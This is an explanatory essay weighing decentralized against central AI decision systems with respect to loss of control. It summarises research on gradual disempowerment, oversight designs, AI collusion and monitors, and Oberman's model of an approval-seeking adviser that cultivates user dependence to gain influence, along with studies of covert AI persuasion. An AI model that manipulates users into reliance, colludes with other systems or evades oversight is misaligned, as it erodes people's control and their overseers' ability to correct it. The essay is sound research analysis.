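# Does decentralizing human-AI decision systems reduce the risk of losing control?

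## The claim, its terms and the case for it

In a decentralized human-AI decision system, many people, with help from many AI systems, reach a decision that no single person, company or machine could reach alone. Some researchers think this is a safer way to use powerful AI than giving one central system the authority to act. They worry about loss of control, which means that people can no longer steer or correct the outcomes they care about. Similar, older ideas appear in the theory of juries and markets, and in constitutions that divide power among branches of government.

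A city with a billion dollars to spend next year could have a single AI system read the accounts, forecast each department's needs and set the budget, which the treasury would then pay out. Alternatively, ten thousand residents could each draw up a budget with an AI adviser, and the city could spend according to the average. These advisers would be suggestion-only, meaning they could recommend more money for drainage or flag an odd figure in the bus accounts, but only a person could act on their advice. If the single system overrated roads, the error would distort the whole city's budget. The same error by one resident's adviser would have little effect, because the resident might ignore it, and even a resident who accepted all the advice would barely change the average.

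On those assumptions the second city is safer. But suppose that one company supplies all ten thousand advisers. Without advice, residents would give parks 10 percent on average. Every adviser recommends 14 percent, and each resident moves halfway from their own figure to the adviser's. Parks then receive 12 percent, so twenty million dollars have been redirected although nobody gave an order. A person's reliance, written ε, is the fraction of their behaviour that follows the advice. It runs from 0 (the advice changes nothing) to 1 (the advice settles everything). Steering is the change in a population's behaviour that an observer can trace to the suggestions, measured against what the same people would have done without them. If b is the unadvised average and a is the advice, steering in this simple case is ε(a − b), or 0.5 × (14 − 10) = 2 percentage points. If half the advisers had recommended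 14 percent and the other half 6, their effects would have cancelled out. Much of the dispute is about which of these situations real systems resemble.

### What it means to lose control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with regaining control extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is. In the familiar version, a capable system with its own goals suddenly evades oversight and seizes what it needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also lists people passively ceding control, people deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems, and AI systems slowly gaining economic, cultural and governmental influence.

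*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control slowly. It argues that economies and states serve human interests today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. Firms that keep people in charge of decisions lose ground to firms that do not, and the winners use their money to shape law and opinion in favour of further replacement. The process ends with people unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. Thousands of separate firms and agencies, each choosing freely, could bring this about, so spreading decisions over many parties does not prevent it unless something else holds them back. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises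 two such scenarios and notes that accounts of this kind assume, openly or tacitly, that AI progress will be uninterrupted.

Most of these definitions leave control itself undefined. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense is always relative to a particular person or group and to a particular level. For example, the city as a whole may keep control of its budget while one neighbourhood loses all say over its own streets. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. One failure the paper lists is a group being unable to come together to choose goals at all, and the second city is more exposed to this than the first. Ten thousand residents who deadlock over the budget have lost control of it, even if every adviser behaved perfectly.

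Domination, as the political philosopher Philip Pettit uses the term, means being subject to a power that could interfere at will, whether or not it ever does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the standard example of a slave whose well-meaning master leaves him alone. The slave suffers little interference, but he is unfree because the master could change his mind tomorrow and would answer to nobody. A city's residents can likewise be dominated even if they get every outcome they want. If a central AI sets exactly the budget they would have chosen, but an official can rewrite its instructions without answering to them, the official dominates them even before changing anything.

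Central control may not always dominate the people under it. Pettit gives the example of Andrea, who hands Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on twenty-four hours' notice. Bob can refuse her, but only on her instructions, so his power over her is not arbitrary. A central budget system that answered to residents in this way might not dominate them either. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, discusses Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram's argument that government by algorithm could even reduce domination, provided citizens have equal influence over the algorithm, because it has no will of its own and leaves less room for officials' discretion or moods. Hamilton himself argues that advertising and social media algorithms already dominate their users without compelling them, because users adapt to the algorithms and cannot hold their makers to account. His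 example is a man who uses private browsing to shop for an engagement ring, in case advertisements on other devices give away the surprise. On this argument, an adviser's owner could dominate the person it advises even if the adviser cannot act.

### Where a centre can hide

"Decentralized" means spread over many parties, but the word is of little use unless one says what is spread. Three layers matter. The first is the models, meaning who owns and trains the AI systems. The second is the decisions, meaning who chooses and who can refuse. The third is the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns many judgements into one result, such as a vote, a market price or the formula a website uses to rank comments.

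A system can be dispersed on one layer and concentrated on another. *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen, Decentralization Research Center, October 2026) maps the field using thirty-six interviews and nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards. They found that chip manufacturing and the training of frontier models remain concentrated, but that working alternatives exist everywhere else and do not depend on matching the frontier. The map is evidence that people can build alternatives. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the interviewees build and study these alternatives, and a working system may be small. The two exceptions are also large. The residents of the second city might choose among fifty adviser apps from fifty local firms that all send their questions to the same frontier model. Decisions would be dispersed among residents, and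 the apps among firms, but the model would have a single owner.

The aggregation rule is easier to overlook. Suppose three residents would give a new swimming pool 0, 0 and 30 percent of a fund. The mean is 10 percent and the median is 0, so whoever chooses between them decides whether the pool gets any money, without persuading anyone. This makes the rule a natural target for capture, in which a small group gains lasting control of a system that many people were meant to run.

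### How the main designs work

The proposal nearest to the second city comes from Louis Rosenberg, who founded Unanimous AI in 2014. In an article for VentureBeat, he presented networked human groups as a safer path to superintelligence than building an AI and trying to align it with human values, because the people in the groups would bring those values with them. *Collective Superintelligence* (Rosenberg, 2025) describes how the system works. Conversation works best among four to seven people, and with more than fifteen or twenty it becomes a lecture. Rosenberg's software therefore divides a large group into small ones, for instance a hundred people into fourteen groups, and adds a "surrogate agent" run by a large language model to each. The surrogate follows its group's discussion, distils the main points and passes them to surrogates in other groups, which voice them as ordinary conversation.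 It adds no outside information. A second kind of program, the contributor agent, does supply facts and arguments, but only for the people to consider. A domineering speaker can sway their own small group, but their idea must then win support again in every other group.

The measured results concern accuracy. When about 240 people guessed the number of gumballs in a jar, they were off by 55 percent on average as individuals, by 25 percent when the researchers averaged their guesses, and by 12 percent when they deliberated through the software. In a test fairly close to a city budget, groups of 25 baseball fans had a fixed payroll to spend on players for a fantasy team, with a contributor agent in each subgroup of five to supply statistics. Over ten weeks the groups reached the 73rd percentile, while their members individually averaged the 50th, and 87 percent of participants agreed that the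 agent's information had strengthened their decisions. That last figure shows what participants believed about the advice, not how far they followed it or what they would have done had it been wrong. More recently, Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups*, had groups of 25 to 30 fans predict basketball games against the bookmakers' spread. The groups got 62 percent of 50 games right, where chance would give 50 percent, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). Accuracy rose to 68 percent when the researchers left out the 12 games with the slowest discussion.

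None of these experiments put control at risk, so none could show that the design protects it. The design is also less dispersed than it looks, because although people make the decisions, surrogates carry every idea that passes between groups. Rosenberg's surrogates also adjust their wording and emphasis to convey how strongly a group feels. If the same language model runs all of them, a slight bias in how it summarizes would affect every group at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes many supposedly separate parts fail together.

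Eric Drexler, a researcher long associated with Oxford, divides the AI's work instead. He proposes an "open agency" in place of a single agent that holds its own goals, forms plans that nobody else can read, and acts on them. People state a goal, several generative models produce competing plans, and other systems criticize and compare the plans. People then choose one, and separate systems carry it out in bounded steps, each with a budget and a deadline. Monitors report back during the work so that people can revise the plan. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later restatement, he compares this to the way institutions already manage large projects, in which no one person understands everything. The structure is supposed to provide safety, so that no single component has to be trustworthy.

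Drexler says explicitly that he is describing roles and that arbitrarily capable models could fill any of them. This has two consequences for the comparison with central control. First, his executing systems act, so the protection of suggestion-only AI covers only the planning stage. Second, he doesn't specify how many people choose, so an open agency could serve a city assembly or a single mayor equally well. When people pick one of eight draft budgets, they contribute three bits of information (2³ = 8) to a budget that may contain many thousands. The proposing systems supply the rest, unless people also send drafts back with detailed objections, which Drexler's cycle of revision allows.

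The plurality programme of the economist Glen Weyl and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, starts from existing institutions. In a talk that the Harvard Gazette reported in *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, Weyl argued that corporations, democracies and religions are already superintelligences because they do things no individual can. In his view, engineers make digital systems dangerous when they separate them from people, because the systems lose the feedback that would keep them stable. The programme's best-known tool is Polis, which Taiwan used in 2015 during a public fight over Uber's arrival. Tang explains in *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care* that participants can agree or disagree with short statements but cannot reply to them. The software groups people by their pattern of answers, then gives prominence to statements that win support across groups. This aggregation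 rule is designed to reward agreement between groups, whereas a simple count would favour the larger group.

Taiwan later used a fuller version against investment scams that relied on faked videos. The government sent 200,000 text messages inviting people to take part, and 447 demographically representative citizens then deliberated at 44 virtual tables. AI systems transcribed and facilitated the discussions, and language models combined the proposals as they came in. By Tang's account, the final package won more than 85 percent support across parties, and the legislature passed the amendments within months. In the longer term, Tang imagines many small AI systems, each serving one place or community, with capped resources, an expiry date and no power to widen its remit without fresh democratic approval. These systems would deal with each other under shared rules, and problems would go to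 the most local level able to solve them. Taiwan's process was also still centralized in places, because somebody chose the bridging formula and the proposals from all 44 tables were summarized by the same machine process before the legislature saw them.

Ben Goertzel wants to decentralize the intelligence itself. His team is building Hyperon, a design for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) that combines neural networks with explicit logical reasoning. He intends to run it on a blockchain network of ordinary computers with no central owner. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, he argues that decentralization is not safe by itself and that safety depends on seven conditions, including whether outsiders can see what a system is doing, whether a defector can copy it and run the copy alone, and whether an early lead favours attack or defence.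 Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, does not meet the copying condition, because anyone can download them and train the safety behaviour away. Goertzel argues that Hyperon's value would lie in the live network, with its shared knowledge and reputations, so a stolen copy would soon fall behind.

Goertzel acknowledges weaknesses in this argument. A terrorist group might need only one narrow capability, such as designing a pathogen, and a copy a tenth as intelligent as the whole could be enough. A state might rebuild the network's advantages elsewhere. Large holders of the network's tokens could capture its governance, a problem he calls unsolved. The argument also concerns a system that has not yet shown the abilities it presupposes. If the system succeeded, general intelligence would run on scattered ordinary machines. Governments would then no longer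 have large data centres to watch, and an internationally verified pause in AI development would be very hard to enforce, a drawback Goertzel openly accepts. Of the four designs, his is furthest from the second city, because it spreads ownership of the AI widely without requiring people to make each decision.

### Barak's case against a single ruler

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety, made the political argument for dispersal in a July 2026 essay, *All Watched Over*. He starts from scaling laws, the finding that models improve as developers use more computation, data and power. In the 1970s, hobbyists could hope that computers would free people from large institutions because computers were becoming small and cheap, but AI systems are growing larger and more expensive. Barak therefore worries that power could by default be concentrated in a few firms or governments,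 or in the AI itself. One idea he criticizes, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has raised with many caveats, is that AI systems aligned with human values could decide how to distribute resources to people. This is the first city on the scale of an economy, and Barak thinks it looks rather close to a benevolent dictatorship.

Barak uses history to answer those who want a trusted party in charge for safety's sake. He argues that some of the threats governments invoked during the McCarthy era, and before Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance, were real, but that the loss of liberty was still not worth it. He credits the United States' success over the past 250 years to checks and balances rather than to the virtue of its presidents. He concludes that "no party should have a monopoly on intelligence", including a well-behaved AI. He also doubts that a society can reach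 a decentralized future by centralized means.

This argument is more about domination than about error. It gives a reason to refuse a central ruler even if that ruler would choose well, and the danger that a small group might seize a central AI strengthens the argument. But it does not show that dispersed systems keep people in control. The American constitution divides power among a few institutions that can each block the others and that answer to voters. A market in AI advice has many more parties, but so far they are much less able to block one another and much less accountable to voters.

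### The argument in five premises

Together, these proposals suggest an argument that people are less likely to lose control if many of them keep making the decisions, each with advice from separate AI sources that can only make suggestions, than if one central AI decides. A central system can borrow some of these protections. The first city could hire independent auditors, give the council a veto or try each change in one district before adopting it everywhere. Each premise therefore has to be true of the dispersed arrangement, and more so than of a well-run central one. The premises also depend on one another, because a company that supplies most of the advice will find it hard to sway a population only if people often ignore that advice or have other advisers.

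1. Advice can be ignored. Bad advice from a suggestion-only system does nothing until a person acts on it, so every user is a point at which an error can stop. Evidence against this would be reliance that stays high when the advice is wrong, or that climbs over the years as people lose the skill to judge it. Rosenberg himself expects managers to defer to AI systems once these seem to know more than people do. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, compares AI advice to nudges, such as enrolling employees in a pension plan they are free to leave. A nudge removes no option, yet he fears that nudging by AI, across all of life, would wear away people's ability to govern themselves. He also cites a 2022 analysis that found no evidence for nudges once its authors had corrected for publication bias, so the strength of the effect is itself in doubt.

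2. Independent errors cancel. If ten thousand advisers make unrelated mistakes of similar size, as often too high as too low, the typical error of their average is a hundredth of a single adviser's. The premise fails to the extent that advisers make correlated errors, meaning mistakes that different advisers tend to make on the same cases and in the same direction. A useful measure is the effective number of advisers: how many fully independent ones would give the same accuracy as the correlated ones at hand. If fifty competing products turned out to be worth two or three independent advisers, very little of this protection would remain.

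3. Nobody can move everyone at once. With many suppliers, whoever corrupts one of them reaches only its customers, much as a loud voice in Rosenberg's design reaches only one room. What would count against the premise is measured steering on the scale of a whole population, established by comparing people who received the suggestions with similar people who did not. Finding that most users follow the advice is not enough, because they might have done the same without it. Small individual effects could be sufficient: in the parks example every resident kept half of their own opinion, and the money moved all the same.

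4. Rival systems check one another. A critic that does well by finding faults in other systems' plans has reason to expose them, and Drexler relies on such opposed roles to keep AI systems from colluding, which other researchers doubt they would. Monitors that overlook faults in systems resembling themselves would be evidence against the premise. So would competitors whose behaviour converges without any agreement between them. Rivalry can also push the wrong way. In the account that Kulveit and colleagues give of gradual disempowerment, competition is the very thing that drives firms to take people out of their decisions.

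5. Failures stay local and reversible. When one of Tang's local stewards goes wrong, the damage should stop at the edge of its remit, and the people nearby should be able to see it, contest it and undo it. A common-cause failure would break the first half of this, for instance a faulty update that reached every adviser in the city on the same night. Irreversible harm breaks the second half, and Goertzel concedes that no network, however quick to respond, can recall a released pathogen. Speed of correction matters as well. The first city can withdraw a bad budget with one order, if somebody is willing to give it and the system obeys, whereas the second may have to persuade several thousand people that their advisers misled them. The relevant measurement is how long each takes from discovering a fault to repairing it, and how much harm accumulates in between.

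## How advice that can be ignored becomes control

The idea that an AI is safe if it can only talk is older than today's chatbots. Researchers called a system that answers questions and has no other way of acting on the world an oracle. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) traces the proposal to a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom and to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A similar recent proposal is the non-agentic "Scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described in 2025. The idea has had a known weakness from the beginning, which is that an oracle can act on the world by persuading the person who reads its answers. In 2017 Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke tried to remove the motive to persuade, with an oracle that chooses each answer as if nobody would ever read it. By contrast, companies train today's commercial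 advisers partly on whether readers liked the answers.

Adam Oberman, of McGill University and the Mila institute in Quebec, asks how this worry develops over a long relationship. In his example, a driver asks an assistant for directions and stops checking them because they are usually right. A year later, the driver follows every turn and could not work out the route alone. The driver still wants to go to the same places, but has developed a habit of not overruling the advice.

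### How reliance grows in Oberman's model

The model runs in rounds, one per exchange. In each round the person does what they would have done anyway with probability 1 − ε, and does what the message directs with probability ε. This is the same reliance as in the parks example, where it stayed at 0.5. Oberman lets it change from one round to the next:

ε(t+1) = (1 − δ)ε(t) + η(1 − ε(t))

Here ε(t) is reliance in round t, δ is the share of existing reliance that fades each round, and η is how strongly the adviser's message builds new reliance. Flattering or dependence-building messages have a high η, while a plain helpful answer has an η of zero. The factor 1 − ε(t) makes reliance rise more slowly as it nears 1. With η = 0.01 and no fading, reliance that starts at zero reaches 0.01 after one message, 0.0199 after two and about 0.63 after a hundred. With fading, repeated messages with the same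 η make reliance approach η/(η + δ), which is one half if η and δ are equal.

Even without any wish for power, an adviser might send such messages if its training rewards it for the approval it gets in each round. A plain answer gets the most approval for its content, and a cultivating message gets c less because it is slightly less useful. But users who already defer to an adviser second-guess it less and rate the same answer higher, so Oberman adds αε to each round's approval, where α is the extra approval that comes with full reliance. Starting from zero reliance, a cultivating message therefore lowers approval by c in the current round but raises it by αη in the next round, αη(1 − δ) in the one after, and so on.

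Whether the investment pays depends on how much the adviser's training values later approval. The discount factor γ measures this: approval one round away counts γ times as much as approval now. The returns then add up to γαη/(1 − γ(1 − δ)). Setting that sum equal to c and solving for γ gives the patience threshold:

γ* = c/(αη + c(1 − δ))

At or below the threshold, the adviser does best by always answering plainly, and any reliance fades at rate δ. Above it, the adviser does better by cultivating some reliance. Oberman interprets γ as a feature of the deployment that depends on how much the system remembers and how long the relationship lasts. The same model with the same reward could therefore answer plainly in short sessions and cultivate reliance as a long-term assistant.

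In his worked example α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and δ = 0, so the threshold is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. An adviser with γ = 0.95 is above the threshold, so it cultivates influence in every round until the remaining room for influence is too small to make cultivating worthwhile. That happens when its influence reaches 1 − c(1 − γ)/(αηγ), or about 0.47, which takes 64 rounds starting from zero. From then on the adviser answers plainly, but it keeps its influence because influence doesn't fade in this example. Suppose that in each round the person can do a hard task they value or an easy one they don't, and that alone they would always do the hard one. If the adviser now pushes the easy task, the person does it 47 percent of the time. With γ = 0.99 the figure would be about 90 percent.

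The result is sensitive to the assumption that reliance never fades. If it faded by 5 percent per round, the threshold would rise to about 0.952, and the adviser with γ = 0.95 would never cultivate reliance. In the model, then, an approval-seeking adviser can have a reason to build dependence, but whether real advisers do depends on rates that still need to be measured.

### What a check, a cap and a reset can bound

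A regulator might test an adviser once, before release, to confirm that users begin with low reliance and that no single message can shift behaviour by more than the current ε, the fraction of behaviour that follows advice. In the model, a message affects only that fraction, so every later message passes the second test automatically, even as ε climbs. Oberman proves that no bound based only on the starting level of reliance can rule out a nearly total loss if it ignores how long the relationship lasts.

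A cap is a limit on ε that the conversation cannot change. Oberman defines a person's power as the value they can guarantee themselves whatever the adviser says. If each round is worth between 0 and 1, a cap of ε̄ limits the loss of power to ε̄/(1 − γ)². This loss can still be large, because one diverted step may spoil everything that follows. With γ = 0.9, a person can gain at most 10, and a 5 percent cap still allows a loss of up to 5. With γ = 0.95, the formula does not rule out a total loss unless the cap is below 5 percent. Even with a cap, the adviser has a reason to cultivate reliance up to the limit.

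A memory reset returns reliance to its starting level after a fixed number of rounds, which can leave an adviser too little time to benefit from cultivating it. In a 15-round session, a cultivating message in the first round raises approval in the other fourteen, for a discounted gain of about 0.097, just less than the 0.1 the adviser loses by sending it. In a 16-round session the gain is about 0.102, so cultivating is worthwhile. Reliance rises only slightly just past this threshold. The adviser's best policy in 16 rounds is to cultivate once, which takes reliance to 0.01, and in 30 rounds it is to cultivate twelve times, which takes reliance to about 0.11. But the reset only reduces the incentive to cultivate and does not directly limit influence. An adviser that built rapport ten times as fast, for whatever reason, could raise reliance to 0.77 by the end of a 15-round session.

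None of the three safeguards undoes what has already happened. Oberman shows this with a world that has one good state and one bad state, where nobody can leave the bad one. If a cap holds reliance at 5 percent and the adviser always pushes towards the bad state, the person's chance of still being in the good state after fifty rounds is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8 percent. Likewise, someone who sells a house on bad advice does not get it back when the app clears the conversation from its memory.

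The guarantee can also shrink while the person is doing well. An adviser that always recommends what the person would have chosen leaves them no worse off, but at ε = 0.47 they could not fully resist the adviser if it changed. Oberman connects this to domination in Pettit's sense.

### What the model leaves out

The model has one person and one adviser, so it leaves out the possibility that a second adviser might contradict the first. The panels discussed in the next section depend on that possibility. The model's guarantees also apply to a single relationship, not to a society. Oberman points out that the people who would enforce a cap use advisers too, so it is an open question whether any cap stays independent of the advice it is meant to limit.

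People in the model also don't learn anything from advice. A driver told to turn left might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route, but Oberman's driver either turns left or carries on as before. Reliance in his equation responds only to cultivation, not to the quality of the advice. He chose this because he wanted guarantees that hold in the worst case, but it means the equation doesn't predict how people behave. He also holds the person's wants and skills fixed. In practice, people who stop navigating get worse at it, and neither a cap nor a reset restores the skill.

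### How much of the advice people follow

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the cleanest estimate of ε for a single exchange. In the experiment, 400 South Korean employees divided a hypothetical retirement balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each was then randomly shown one of two AI-generated portfolios, one aggressive and one conservative, and could revise their own. The gap between the two groups' final portfolios, measured along a line from the conservative recommendation to the aggressive one, was about 37 percent of the line's length. Four in five participants revised their portfolios, and nearly all of those moved towards the advice, on average about halfway.

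Two OpenAI models produced the two portfolios from the same product information, and participants did not know which model had advised them. A supplier that swapped one model for the other would therefore have changed how much risk these savers took, even without intending to. The advice had no detectable effect on return per unit of risk. Adding a short explanation did not change how closely people followed the recommendation, which is evidence against the idea that explanations alone make people more selective.

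The figures are quite different for other tasks. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with a representative British sample of 2,302 people, in which participants discussed health, careers or relationships with GPT-4o for twenty minutes. Of those who did, 75 percent later reported following its advice, and their well-being did not improve. The share who followed the advice was 60 percent for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. These are self-reports, and some people may have followed advice to do what they had already planned, so 75 percent is not an estimate of ε.

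*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, reports an experiment in which charitable donations did not differ measurably between people who talked to an AI, people who talked to another person, and people who received no advice. Participants nevertheless judged the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. People can evidently approve of an adviser without relying on its advice, which does not fit well with a model in which approval and reliance rise together.

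### The errors people let through

A person can serve as a check on a machine's errors only if they reject its bad advice more often than its good advice. Psychologists studied failures to do this long before chatbots existed. One such failure is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendations without enough checking. One result is errors of commission, in which people follow a recommendation despite evidence against it.

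In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning problems whose intuitive answer is wrong, along with an AI assistant that was sometimes faulty. Across three experiments with 1,372 participants, people accepted faulty reasoning 73.2 percent of the time and overruled it 19.7 percent, according to Kyle Orland's Ars Technica article *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking*. In the third experiment, half the participants earned 20 cents for each correct response and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected faulty advice 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent without these incentives, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*.

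Wrong advice can also displace correct answers that people would otherwise have given. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), the AI's advice was usually wrong and participants were free not to answer. Access to the advice almost eliminated "I don't know" responses. When nothing was at stake, people with the AI answered more questions than people without it, but got fewer right and were more confident. Rewarding accuracy led them to consult the AI less and admit ignorance somewhat more often. The paper compares this with work from 2000 by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who found that holding people accountable for accuracy reduces errors of commission.

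In the city that averages ten thousand residents' budgets, each resident moves the average by only a ten-thousandth of any change they make, so they have little reason to spend an evening checking their adviser's figures. A finance committee whose members must defend one budget in public has much more reason to check. Being able to ignore advice is less useful to people who gain almost nothing by scrutinizing it, so a well-run central body could have the advantage here. However, nobody has compared the two arrangements, and if the committee's members come to rely on their adviser, the adviser's influence extends to the whole budget.

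### Persuasion in the laboratory and in ordinary use

Conversation makes AI more persuasive than a recommendation on a screen, and developers can increase the effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Further training for persuasion raised a model's persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and better instructions raised it by up to 27 percent. Personalization and larger models had smaller effects. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, which suggests that good reasons don't fully explain why an adviser is persuasive.

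Participants in such experiments discuss a set topic with a chatbot that is trying to convince them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead let people choose the topic. They built a chatbot service and gave 3,160 registered voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever there was a natural opening. Opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end, some people who had used the ordinary chatbot had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject, and their opinions moved by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a yes-or-no vote, the shifts would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points.

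Lack of opportunity explains part of the gap. Two in five people in the covert group never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added features to prompt talk about the economy. But the estimated effect on those who did receive the arguments was still only 0.068, and people whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many chances to persuade them were no more persuaded than the rest. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this might lose customers.

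This is good evidence against the fear that a chatbot can covertly reverse its users' political views during unrelated conversations. It is much less reassuring about advisers that people consult on the matter they are deciding. A resident who opens a budget adviser has already raised the topic, so the 0.36 from one focused conversation, or the 37 percent from the pension experiment, is a better guide. Velez and colleagues also deliberately restrained their chatbot and changed only its instructions. A company willing to retrain its model could presumably influence users more, at a greater risk of discovery.

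Writing assistants influence people differently, by supplying words before anyone has asked for an opinion. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant that favoured one side. The assistant changed the views they expressed in their texts and in a survey afterwards. It was of the GPT-3 generation, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to current products, though the direction probably still holds.

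*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how advice can become control without anyone feeling pushed. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect, but it exposes a gap in the premise that advice can be ignored, because people who are free to reject any suggestion they see still cannot ask for one they never thought of. In Oberman's terms, such a writer may have a low ε for every message and still end up with an essay the assistant has largely shaped.

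### What happens over weeks and months

Oberman's argument depends on reliance growing with use, and there is some evidence that it does. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five consecutive days. Their stated readiness to take its advice rose by about 0.08 standard deviations per session, and it rose even among those whose chatbot remembered nothing from one day to the next. This bears on the memory reset, which lowers the person's reliance in Oberman's model, because deleting a chatbot's records does not remove its user's habits. Most participants also ended the week less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances or experts for advice, which could make it harder to stop using a chatbot that advises them badly.

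But the same study found no general loss of judgment. In a closing task, people whose chatbot had remembered them accepted no more impossible suggestions than anyone else, although they may have accepted more of the plausible ones. Five days is also a short time. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. Their average self-rated dependence rose from 6.0 to 6.9 on a scale from 5 to 20, even as their feelings about AI, both good and bad, weakened. The sample is small and dependence was still low, but the change is in the direction Oberman predicts.

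Flattery may not be the main cause of reliance. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), which varied how warm an AI was and how closely it fitted its answers to the user's situation, trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance, while other kinds of trust did not. In a month-long trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), an AI designed to seek a relationship improved people's mood at first, but the effect shrank with repeated use. If competent help builds reliance, then plain answers also have an η above zero, and people will come to depend even on advisers that have no incentive to encourage dependence. A reset, which removes that incentive, would then slow the growth of reliance but not stop it.

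Some effects of advice fade. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it. Opinions shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, but three weeks later the shift had shrunk to 0.101. Opinion is not the same as reliance, but the finding makes it doubtful that δ is zero.

The largest study of ordinary use is *Who's in Charge?* by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026). They worked with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and used AI classifiers to check 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, hand over a moral judgment, or act against their own values. The classifiers found a severe risk of false belief, the most common of the three, in 0.076 percent of conversations. That would be about 76,000 a day if people had a hundred million conversations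 daily. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software.

Visible harm was rarer. People had apparently adopted a false belief in 0.048 percent of conversations, and had acted in a way that did not fit their values in 0.018 percent. Some had sent a partner or relative a message the AI drafted, then come back to say "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably minimums, because people who regret following advice may not return to tell the chatbot. They looked at single conversations, so they could not see whether anyone's reliance was growing. Among conversations that users chose to rate, risky ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether this reflected a change in behaviour or in who was rating.

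Those ratings also bear on the approval bonus in Oberman's model. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe risk more often than to the average conversation. Ratings were well below average where users had acted against their values, often with signs of regret, but above average where they had adopted a false belief. Rewarding approval can therefore also reward errors that users don't notice. However, the researchers also used one of Anthropic's preference models, which score answers during training, to choose among answers to 360 test prompts, and this did not much change the share that encouraged users to hand over their judgment. The motive Oberman describes is plausible, but this test did not find a strong effect.

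### When people follow too little

Many experiments find the opposite problem. People who get advice typically give too much weight to their own first opinion, a habit psychologists call egocentric discounting. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) reviews this work and reports that, in numerical estimates, perfect advice moved people's final answers almost 50 percent of the way toward the advice, average advice about 30 percent and persistently bad advice about 10 percent. So people do respond to the quality of advice, which Oberman's equation leaves out, but they underuse even perfect advice and still give some weight to bad advice.

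How well they notice seems to depend on feedback. Studies reviewed in *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) found that people who rarely learn how an AI performed fall back on rules of thumb, which lead some to trust it too much and others too little. Choi and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which people combined an algorithm's forecast with their own but barely adjusted the weighting according to which was more informative. Together with the reasoning experiments, this suggests that the usual problem is that people struggle to tell good advice from bad. If so, telling everyone to rely less on AI would prevent some errors but also lose some useful advice.

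Advice can help people considerably. In the experiments by Shaw and Nave, an accurate AI made up for some of what people lost under time pressure and increased what they gained from incentives. Choi and colleagues also point to a study in which automated investment advice improved investors' diversification and risk-adjusted returns, most of all for those who had been poorly diversified. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and by that definition these people gained control by following advice. They also lost some by Oberman's measure, because they could guarantee themselves less if the adviser worked against them. Whether the gain or the loss matters more depends on how likely the adviser is to go wrong and whether the person would find out in time to stop following it.

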